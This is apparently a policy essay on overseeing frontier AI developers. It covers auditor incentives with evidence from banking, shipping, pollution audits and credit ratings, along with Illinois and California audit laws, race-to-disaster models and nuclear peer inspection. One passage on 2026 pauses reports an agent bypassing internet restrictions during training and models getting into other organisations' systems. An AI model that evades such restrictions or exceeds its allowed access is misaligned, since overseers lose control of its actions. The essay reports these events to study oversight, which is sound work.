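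Lucca and colleagues found that more people moved both into and out of regulation when US states enforced banking rules more strictly, though considerably fewer left than joined. They concluded that this pattern fits the idea of regulation as training better than the idea of jobs as rewards. This is somewhat reassuring, but data on job moves across a whole profession could miss a few corrupt bargains, and one bargain over a dangerous AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

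Regulators who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to prefer complicated ones. An AI safety reviewer might favour elaborate tests that only a few specialists can run, even where a simple limit on compute would work as well. If several overseers each used different elaborate tests, these specialists would have even more work.

Movement in both directions can also improve oversight. A reviewer who has worked at a developer knows where staff might hide bad news, and a developer that hires a former reviewer gains someone who knows what a proper examination involves. Oversight loses the most when a reviewer stops reviewing and starts building. Someone who leaves a public regulator for a developer's safety team still examines AI systems, but only that company's, and under managers who benefit from a release.

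Governments could bar reviewers from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. Lucca and colleagues warned that limits on movement may make it harder for regulators to attract and keep the brightest people, since part of the appeal is the chance of a well-paid job later. A unit's size eventually settles at the number of people it hires each year divided by the fraction who leave. A unit that hires five people a year and loses 14% of its staff will settle at about 36. If a ban halved departures to 7%, the unit would eventually double in size, as long as it could still hire five people a year. If the ban also halved recruitment, the unit would be no larger than before, and it might have lost the applicants with the best prospects elsewhere.

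## Evidence from industries where firms choose their regulator or auditor

Competition between regulators lowers standards only if firms move across borders because regulation differs and governments write their rules with those moves in mind. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking, and finds that these two conditions are rarely both met. Usually, politics inside each state or country produces its own mix of rules, and firms choose among them. When rules converge, the cause is more often deliberate agreement or imitation than competition between regulators.

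The usual example of a race to the bottom is New Jersey, which loosened its company law in 1889 to attract corporations from other states. Lamoreaux calls that story overstated in *Antitrust Regulation*. A later chapter, *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations* (Lamoreaux 2023), describes how New Jersey's changes encouraged states to pass corporate taxes that gave them a new source of revenue. States that lose companies to a laxer neighbour can evidently respond without loosening their own laws.

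Races do sometimes happen, as in the lopsided reactions Konisky and Woods found among US states enforcing environmental law. For surface mining, these reactions were stronger under Republican presidents. Federal supervision of the states may have been lighter in those years, but the pattern alone doesn't show that.

The survey is more reassuring about governments competing for factories than about AI audits, because its first condition is much easier to meet when developers hire their own auditors. A developer can escape its auditor by signing a contract with another one, whereas a manufacturer may have to build a new plant to escape its regulator.

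### Choosing, paying and leaving

An overseer may go easy on a firm because the firm chose it for its leniency, pays it, or can leave if it refuses approval. These causes usually occur together, but they can be separated. A state agency could assign an auditor and still require the developer to pay. A developer could also choose and pay an auditor under a seven-year contract that neither side may end early, so it couldn't leave after a bad report.

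A simple calculation shows how the causes work. Suppose an auditor finds that a client has failed. Let v be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, s the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of losing it, c the chance that somebody later exposes a false pass, and P what exposure would cost the auditor. If money were all that mattered, the auditor would report honestly when

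cP ≥ sv.

Suppose an auditor has two clients, each worth $10 million in future profit, and an honest report makes losing one of them 40 percentage points more likely. An honest report then costs the auditor $4 million on average. If being exposed for a false pass would cost it both clients, or $20 million, a false pass is profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 20%.

Making it harder for firms to leave lowers s. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund brings s close to zero, because an honest report no longer reduces their income. Re-checking some of their work raises c. The formula leaves out another effect of letting firms choose their auditor. A developer can pick an auditor who sincerely believes an easy test is enough, and so get a lenient audit without the auditor being tempted to misreport.

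### Two supervisors for the same bank

A US bank can operate under a state charter or under a national charter, which makes a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, its main supervisor. In *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System*, Butler and Macey describe this as a choice that banks only "ostensibly" have. One limit is that a state bank with federally insured deposits also has a federal supervisor.

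For many state banks, the law makes the two supervisors take turns. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare them. State and federal examiners visit the same bank at intervals fixed in advance and apply the same rules, so bad banks can't produce a difference in ratings by picking lenient examiners. The study covered exams of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, with a visit every 12 or 18 months, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

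Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when the federal supervisor was in charge.

In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues reported more bank failures and more problem banks in states with more lenient supervisors. A weak local economy could explain this pattern, since it makes banks fail and may make supervisors reluctant to add to banks' problems. But they also found that a state's leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe distress at that bank later, which is harder to attribute to the state's economy alone.

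They attributed the gap to differences in staff and money and in how much each regulator cared about the local economy. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks, although an earlier summary of the work listed capture by local industry as a partial cause.

Because a bank can't choose its next examiner, the rotation largely removes the effect of choice from the comparison. Some threat of leaving remains, since a state supervisor may still worry that an unhappy bank will convert to a national charter. The study mainly provides evidence that overseers with the same rulebook can differ considerably because of their own aims and resources. A common rule for AI would face the same problem if each country's inspectors enforced it on companies that mattered to the local economy.

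Banks that change regulator by switching charter provide a closer test of leaving. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, reported in 2014 that supervisors gave better ratings to banks that had just switched to them than to similar banks, although the newcomers failed more often. That is what one would expect if supervisors compete for banks. Richard Rosen had reached a more favorable view of this competition in 2003, when he found that banks that changed regulator tended to earn higher returns without becoming riskier. Neither study could assign banks to switch at random, and a bank may switch because it has new managers or plans to grow, either of which could affect its later results.

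In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished that agency and barred banks from converting between state and national charters while under a serious enforcement order, unless the regulators involved agreed on a plan to deal with the problem. Banks not under such an order can still choose their regulator and pay its fees. A similar AI rule could let developers change overseers except while an overseer's refusal is in force against them.

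### Ships that change flags

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country that registers it and sets its rules. Open registries accept owners from anywhere. Three of them, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, account for more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. Open registries earn fees from each ship, and an owner who dislikes one registry can move to another without changing where the ship sails.

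Ship registries leave much of the technical inspection to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV that examine hulls and machinery. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Insurers and cargo owners often insist on a reputable one, which limits how lenient a society can be.

That limit doesn't always hold. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. It had changed flag and classification society several times, and had moved to its last society, RINA, in 1998. French courts later found RINA partly to blame.

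The main ship classification societies have a rule to stop owners from escaping repairs by switching societies. The old society must tell the new one what work is outstanding, and the owner must finish anything overdue before the new society will certify the ship. A shared register of refused AI projects would work much the same way, but it would be harder to enforce because a team can give a refused training run a new name, while a ship keeps one identification number for life.

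Port authorities also inspect ships, and the owner doesn't choose them. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum, European port authorities inspect foreign ships against the same international conventions whatever their flag, and other regions have copied the idea. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban one that keeps failing inspections. They inspect a ship more often when its flag or classification society has a poor record, which gives owners a reason to avoid lax ones.

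In a 2008 study of Swedish port inspections from 1996 to 2001, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff reported that inspectors found about 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Some of that fall could be chance, since a ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better next time, and the figure doesn't show how many accidents the inspections prevented. Cariou and Wolff later found, in data from the Indian Ocean region, that ships in poor condition were more likely to change flag or classification society, so port inspections have evidently not stopped owners from shopping around.

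The European Commission is in a similar position to a port authority when it deals with developers that sell models in the EU. But a shipowner can't make money unless the ship enters ports, whereas a developer can train and test a dangerous model before entering any market. A large data centre is probably the closest equivalent to a port at that stage.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

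The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories and published the results in 2013.

The researchers picked about half the factories at random and changed how their audits worked. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

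Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

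Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one. They knew how to measure pollution, so better training alone would not have fixed the old system.

The experiment made several changes at the same time, so it can't show which had the largest effect. It removed the factory's choice of auditor, its control over the fee and its power to leave, and it added re-checks and bonuses. In the formula, these changes pushed s towards zero and raised c. Either effect alone might have been enough.

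### Ease of leaving, payment and re-checks

Vehicle testing comes closer to isolating the effect of how easily customers can leave. In New York State, drivers choose and pay a private garage to test their car's emissions, and the state limits what garages can charge, so they can't compete much on price. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby had considerably higher pass rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

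All the drivers chose and paid their garage, so the main difference between them was how easily they could switch to another. However, garages aren't spread at random, and places with many of them may differ in other ways. Thomas Hubbard's earlier work in California supports the same conclusion. He found that drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

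Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, became a major competitor. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) compared ratings across industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

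Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have differed anyway. A 2015 study by Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition corrupts is therefore weaker for credit ratings than for vehicle tests.

Credit ratings also provide the best test of whether it matters who pays the rater. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap disappeared once S&P charged them too. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had weaker credit, where it had the strongest incentive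 to please issuers. Charging issuers also gave them some power to take their business away, so the study doesn't fully separate the effect of who pays from the effect of issuers being able to leave.

Company audits offer a test of whether re-checking auditors' work makes them stricter. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US body, inspects the work of auditors whose clients sell shares in the United States. For years, some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Clients chose and paid their auditors in both groups. He reported that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

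| Study | What differed | What stayed the same | Cause it comes closest to isolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, US banks | Whether a state or a federal supervisor examined the bank | The bank and the rules | The overseer's own aims and resources |
| Rezende, US banks | Whether the bank had just switched supervisor | The rating scale | Leaving, though switchers may differ in other ways |
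| Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat | Who assigned and paid the auditor, and whether engineers re-checked the work | The pollution limits and many of the audit firms | None alone |
| Bennett and colleagues, New York | How many other garages were nearby | Drivers chose and paid | Leaving |
| Becker and Milbourn, bond ratings | How large a third agency had become | Issuers chose and paid | Leaving, but a later study disputes the result |
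| Jiang and colleagues, bond ratings | Whether investors or issuers paid S&P | The bonds, and Moody's as a benchmark | Payment |
| Phillip Lamoreaux, company accounts | Whether US inspectors could re-check the work | Clients chose and paid | Re-checks |

None of these studies isolates the effect of letting firms choose their auditor. Isolating it would require studying firms that pick an auditor once and can't influence its pay or replace it. It is therefore unclear how much harm comes from letting a developer choose its auditor if the law deals with fees, switching and re-checks.

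### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in mid-2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, but no agency accredits it.

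The Act doesn't provide for anyone to re-check the auditor's work. Re-checking would be hard anyway, because the auditor can see every relevant document, while state officials can receive a redacted copy of its report.

The Act also doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor each year. Outsiders might notice the change, since the developer must publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days of receiving it. But that duty starts only when the developer receives a report, and the Act doesn't expressly address what happens if the developer dismisses an auditor before the report is finished.

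An Illinois auditor also has less power than an overseer as defined here, because it can't stop a model. It judges whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, and a central requirement is to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself. Two developers could both pass while meeting very different standards. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year.

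Because of the revenue threshold, if a team left a large developer for a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would also need no audit, however large the training run. It would still have to publish some basic information about its models and report serious incidents.

California took another approach on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers.

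The first law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state body, the Government Operations Agency, to develop criteria and procedures by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to use one, but those that do may pay it at market rates, again without tying the payment to the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, on grounds such as misleading audit reports or conflicts of interest. Each organisation reports annually on its methods and funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of its audits.

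A developer that has passed such an audit can mention it in court if sued over harm from its AI, though the audit won't settle the case. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. Lawmakers dropped this presumption, which would have given developers a strong reason both to get certified and to look for the most lenient certifier.

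The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out such an audit in California must first register with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registering mostly means supplying information, and the agency must state publicly that it doesn't endorse anyone who is registered.

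AB 1405's strongest rules are about independence. Auditors can't assess their own work, and an audit firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the client in the subject of the audit. People working on an audit can't look for a job with the client until it ends. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them join immediately. The agency may investigate if it receives a complaint, and can remove an auditor from the list. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, which would at least allow a later re-check.

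| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a frontier developer need an audit? | Yes, every year, if its revenue is above $500 million | No | No |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The client, from registered auditors |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | The developer may pay, whatever the result | The law allows reasonable pay and requires no separate payer |
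| Who accredits the auditor? | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency designates it | The agency registers it without endorsing it |
| Does anyone re-check the work? | No provision for it | No routine re-checks, but the agency can end a designation | Only through an investigation after a complaint |
| Can the developer switch? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three laws adopts the central features of the Gujarat experiment, in which someone other than the audited firm assigned and paid the auditor, and engineers repeated some of the auditor's measurements. All three let developers choose and replace their auditors. Banning payment by result prevents a developer from paying more for a favorable audit, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract for an unfavorable one. The White House accord also has each company hire its own auditor.

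The Illinois and California laws might complement each other a little, because an Illinois developer could fill the gap in accreditation by choosing an auditor that California had designated. But California's agency has until 2028 to write its criteria, and the first Illinois audits may begin in January 2028, so few auditors are likely to be designated in time. AB 1405 may not cover Illinois audits at all, because it calls for auditors to list the California laws they work under, and "state law" in its text presumably means California law.

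Under the Illinois Act, large developers already pay the state agency a share of the cost of administering it. If lawmakers amended the Act to add auditors' fees to these payments, the agency could both pay and assign the auditors, which would be a better system.

### Few clients and rare disasters

Reputation is a weaker check on AI auditors than on rating agencies or classification societies. A rating agency or classification society has thousands of customers, and outsiders can compare its record with its rivals'. AI auditors will have a handful of clients, and the failures that matter most may never have happened before.

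Suppose an auditor has n clients of equal value and would lose them all if somebody exposed a false pass. In the formula, P is then nv. The value of a client cancels out, and the auditor reports honestly when

c ≥ s/n.

If an honest report makes an auditor 40 percentage points more likely to lose that client, and exposure of a dishonest report would lose it all its clients, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest depends on how many clients it has. A 0.4% chance of exposure is enough for an auditor with 100 clients, compared with 10% for an auditor with four.

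Outcomes alone won't expose false passes often enough. If a false pass led to a catastrophe 1% of the time and nothing else revealed it, the chance of exposure, c, would be 1%, far below the 10% needed. The size of the catastrophe wouldn't make up for that low chance, because an auditor can't lose more than everything it has.

Customers would also learn too little from outcomes to tell which AI auditors are strict. Suppose one rating agency covers 1,000 bonds, each with a 1% chance of default each year, and a laxer one covers 1,000 with a 2% chance. Investors will see about 10 defaults a year at the first agency and 20 at the second. But a strict AI auditor and a lax one, with a handful of clients each, could both go years without a catastrophe. Customers would then find it as hard to tell the auditors apart as to tell safe developers from unsafe ones.

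Re-checks would make up for much of this. If six large developers each had one audit a year and the state repeated one at random, each false pass would have a one in six chance of being re-checked. If the re-check had an 80% chance of catching a false pass, the overall chance of exposure would be 13%, enough to deter the auditor with four clients from giving one. At a dozen person-weeks per examination, the re-check would take about a quarter of one reviewer's year. The reviewer would need the same access as the original auditor and a different method.

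Random assignment of auditors would probably work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat. There may be only three or four capable auditors for six developers, so an auditor would soon be assigned the same client again, and could hope to sell that client other services in the meantime. Banning such sales would solve part of the problem.

Managers at AI developers have a stronger personal reason than drivers to want an accurate test, because they would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, while a driver who gets a false pass is barely harmed by the extra fumes. Some managers may therefore choose a strict auditor even if the law lets them choose a lax one. But audits matter most at the developers whose managers don't believe the danger is real, and those managers have the most reason to choose an auditor who agrees with them.

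Developers may easily find an auditor who will reach the verdict they want. BSA (2025), a trade group for business software companies, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because it considered AI auditing immature. BSA has a commercial interest in fewer audits, but if it is right, competent and honest auditors could reach quite different verdicts on the same model. A pollution auditor in Gujarat who wanted to please a factory had to report a false number, whereas an AI auditor may be able to please a developer by choosing one defensible test over another. A re-check that only confirmed the test was run properly would not detect this.

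## One limit for all developers, enforced by many inspectors

A team whose project is rejected has a reason to move if another developer's overseers might approve it, and a developer has a reason to rush if its rivals don't have to accept the same delays. A common rule could remove most of both incentives while leaving each developer with its own overseers. The rule would have to be specific enough for different inspectors to reach the same answer. A limit on the share of compute used for capability research would probably be specific enough, because a company's board, an outside auditor and a cloud provider could each measure it.

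### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer can also slow down without anyone else's agreement. Gan calculated that if one of his three competing developers cut its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the level of the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from binding all three to the same limit. Milder cuts by one developer would do about as poorly.

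| Compute the restrained developer spends on capability research | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if the limit binds all three | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the improvement in the first row comes from the restrained developer's own systems, which start with a third of the industry's danger and end with almost none. The rivals contribute little because they still have each other to beat. In Gan's model, arriving a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff, through better odds of winning the prize, by the fraction

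κp(1 − p)Π / (Πp + B).

As before, p is a developer's chance of winning, Π is the prize, B is the value it keeps without the prize, and κ is the advantage of speed. When one developer drops back, each rival's p rises from a third to about a half. If the prize is worth three times B, the fraction falls from 0.33κ to 0.30κ, so the rivals' incentive to hurry falls by only about a tenth.

If one developer shows a little restraint, the others might even speed up. Differentiating the fraction with respect to p, at equal odds, shows that it falls only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the prize and N is the number of developers. With two developers, this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the others go faster. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary, so the first small step of restraint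 brings no response from the others.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the summer of 2026, after their models got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

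OpenAI went further in September, after an agent bypassed internet restrictions during a training run. It stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

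Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The September launches don't show that anyone took advantage of OpenAI's pause, since the companies must have trained those models earlier.

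Developers gave up little in these pauses compared with the restraint in Gan's table. In his main case, a developer level with two rivals has a 33% chance of the prize. Falling two weeks behind lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, while falling six months behind lowers it by nine. Developers may therefore be willing to stop alone to repair a leaking test environment, but unwilling to stop long enough for safety research to catch up.

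Anthropic had already attached a condition to its own commitment to longer pauses. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

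A lead can reduce what a developer loses by pausing, depending on how the winner is decided. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the fastest team always wins, so a leader can use its whole lead for safety work and still come first. In Gan's contest, a head start only improves the odds. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, and a one-year pause would reduce that to 33%. For a developer that starts level with its rivals, the same pause reduces the chance from 33% to 17%. If the prize is worth three times B, both developers lose about a quarter of their expected payoff, so the lead doesn't reduce the share lost by pausing.

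The condition also makes a pause least likely when several developers are closely matched. If every company adopted it, a close race could leave none of them obliged to stop, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic can reply that stopping alone would have achieved little, and Gan's table supports that. But a promise to pause can reassure competitors only if they expect the company to keep it when the race is close.

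### When two rivals will stop together

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two profit-seeking companies would stop without such an agreement.

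In their model, each company advances at full speed until it stops for good. While the more advanced company is still developing, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. Continuing to develop raises a company's future profits at some percentage rate but risks losing them all. The company has reason to stop once the probability of disaster per unit of time exceeds that growth rate, assuming its rival stops too.

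Rivalry delays that point because getting ahead also wins customers from the other company. In one of the paper's examples, progress raises profits at a rate of 0.3 even without rivalry, and the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 in each unit of time. If market shares didn't depend on technology, the companies would stop after about one unit. When shares do depend on technology, a company that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 by making progress, and the companies may continue for about 3.5 units.

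Two rival companies will stop at the limit if each can see at once that the other has stopped. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too. If the rival notices late, the first company to stop falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster.

In another of the paper's examples, delay alone is a small obstacle to stopping. If time is measured in years, disaster comes after one year of racing on average, and the companies discount future profits at 10% a year. Racing forever can then sustain itself only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other company. Stopping first is more profitable even with a 6% chance of surviving until the rival follows, because a safe future is worth about ten times a year's profit and a race to disaster only 1.2 times.

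Distrust is a larger problem. If each company believes there is only an 8.3% chance that its rival would ever stop, no matter what the rival sees, the average delay affects the outcome in an unexpected way.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What the two companies can do |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| 1 year | Only race until disaster |
| 6 months | One stops first and the other follows; a race between two companies willing to stop may still happen |

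If confirming that a rival has stopped takes three years, a company that keeps racing until then faces a long and dangerous wait, so stopping together is worth the risk. With a one-year delay, the wait is short enough that both companies would rather check first, so neither stops. With a six-month delay, a company can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow.

More transparency therefore does harm at first in this example, but only because trust is so low. If each company thought the other had an even chance of stopping, and news took two years to arrive, two companies both willing to stop would race forever at most 4.4% of the time.

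The model probably makes stopping look too attractive, because it assumes that finished systems are safe. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if the danger continues after development ends, companies respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than how high it is. A severe but steady danger would not make them stop, since they would face it whether or not they stopped.

### Keeping pace with safety research

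Stopping for good is an extreme choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same economists let two companies choose any speed and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The companies risk a disaster only when the more advanced one exceeds the level that safety research can handle.

Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full-speed development. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more to both companies than keeping pace with safety research, so keeping pace can't last. Between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or keeping pace can last. Above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer a stable strategy when the companies can see each other's progress.

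For example, if α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and safety research advances at half of full speed, with all rates per year, the two thresholds are 5% and 25%. At three quarters of full speed, they fall to 2.5% and 12.5%. Faster safety research can therefore help companies cooperate, as well as making their systems safer.

Secrecy makes keeping pace harder. A company can develop faster inside its own walls, and its rival learns of this only when it releases the result. By then the cheat has a lead that its rival can't close by racing at the same speed. The paper gives a condition for the longest delay between development and release at which keeping pace still works. With the figures above and a discount rate of 15% a year, it gives these results:

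| Disaster rate while ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which keeping pace works |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% | 6 months |
| 8% | 17 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 15% | 5 years |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

Faster observation never does harm in this model, because the companies already expect each other to keep pace and observation only exposes cheating. The paper suggests using evaluators who work inside a company and follow its unreleased models, such as staff from METR. They wouldn't need the power to stop anything, but they would have to tell every developer promptly if one sped up.

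But even if perfect inspectors let two companies see each other clearly, the companies may still race when the disaster rate is in the middle range, because each expects the other to. A common rule could change that expectation by giving both a published pace to follow.

### What the White House accord leaves out

The White House accord provides for a good deal of inspection but no common pace. Gan describes its four layers:

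1. Internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and does not require them to publish audit results.

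In Gan's model, developers use part of any improvement in safety work to go faster. Raising every developer's safety share to 25% of compute, as the chapter on competition described, therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed would lower the chance to 4%.

The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers didn't speed up. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the chance falls only to 66%.

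A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit. The accord's defenders can also point out that six companies could sign a voluntary text without waiting for Congress, and that the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. That order fits Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with principles and write specific rules once practice has matured. The outside auditors might also become the inspectors in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, if companies let them follow unreleased models and report to one another. Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits will work.

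President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). At the meeting on 3 December, the companies set deadlines for hiring auditors and adopting minimum internal standards, which is progress on the first and third layers. If the minimum standards are specific and the same for all six companies, they will start a common rule on safety work, but a limit on speed would need a separate decision.

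### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear power has had several kinds of inspector for decades. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and operators who misread their instruments let part of the core melt. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed on the lesson to the operators at Three Mile Island.

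That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a commercial reactor joined. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant. It doesn't publish the grades but discusses them in front of the industry's chief executives, who can see which of them is endangering the rest. INPO also collects reports of faults and sends the lessons to every plant.

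Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's liability insurance covers, so each owner has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others operate.

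INPO cannot close a reactor, but the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard account of INPO, thought INPO's influence depended on the threat of an NRC shutdown. His main example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

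Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone. The inspectors also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which both INPO and the NRC had missed during years of visits.

| What helped peer inspection work | Do AI developers share it? |
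|---|---|
| An accident at one company would hurt all the others | Yes, and in a catastrophe even more so |
| Few enough companies for their leaders to know one another | Yes at the frontier, though new companies keep joining |
| Companies lost little by sharing their methods | Mostly not, since developers compete for the same customers and keep training methods secret |
| Insurers required membership and priced bad grades | No comparable insurer covers the whole industry |
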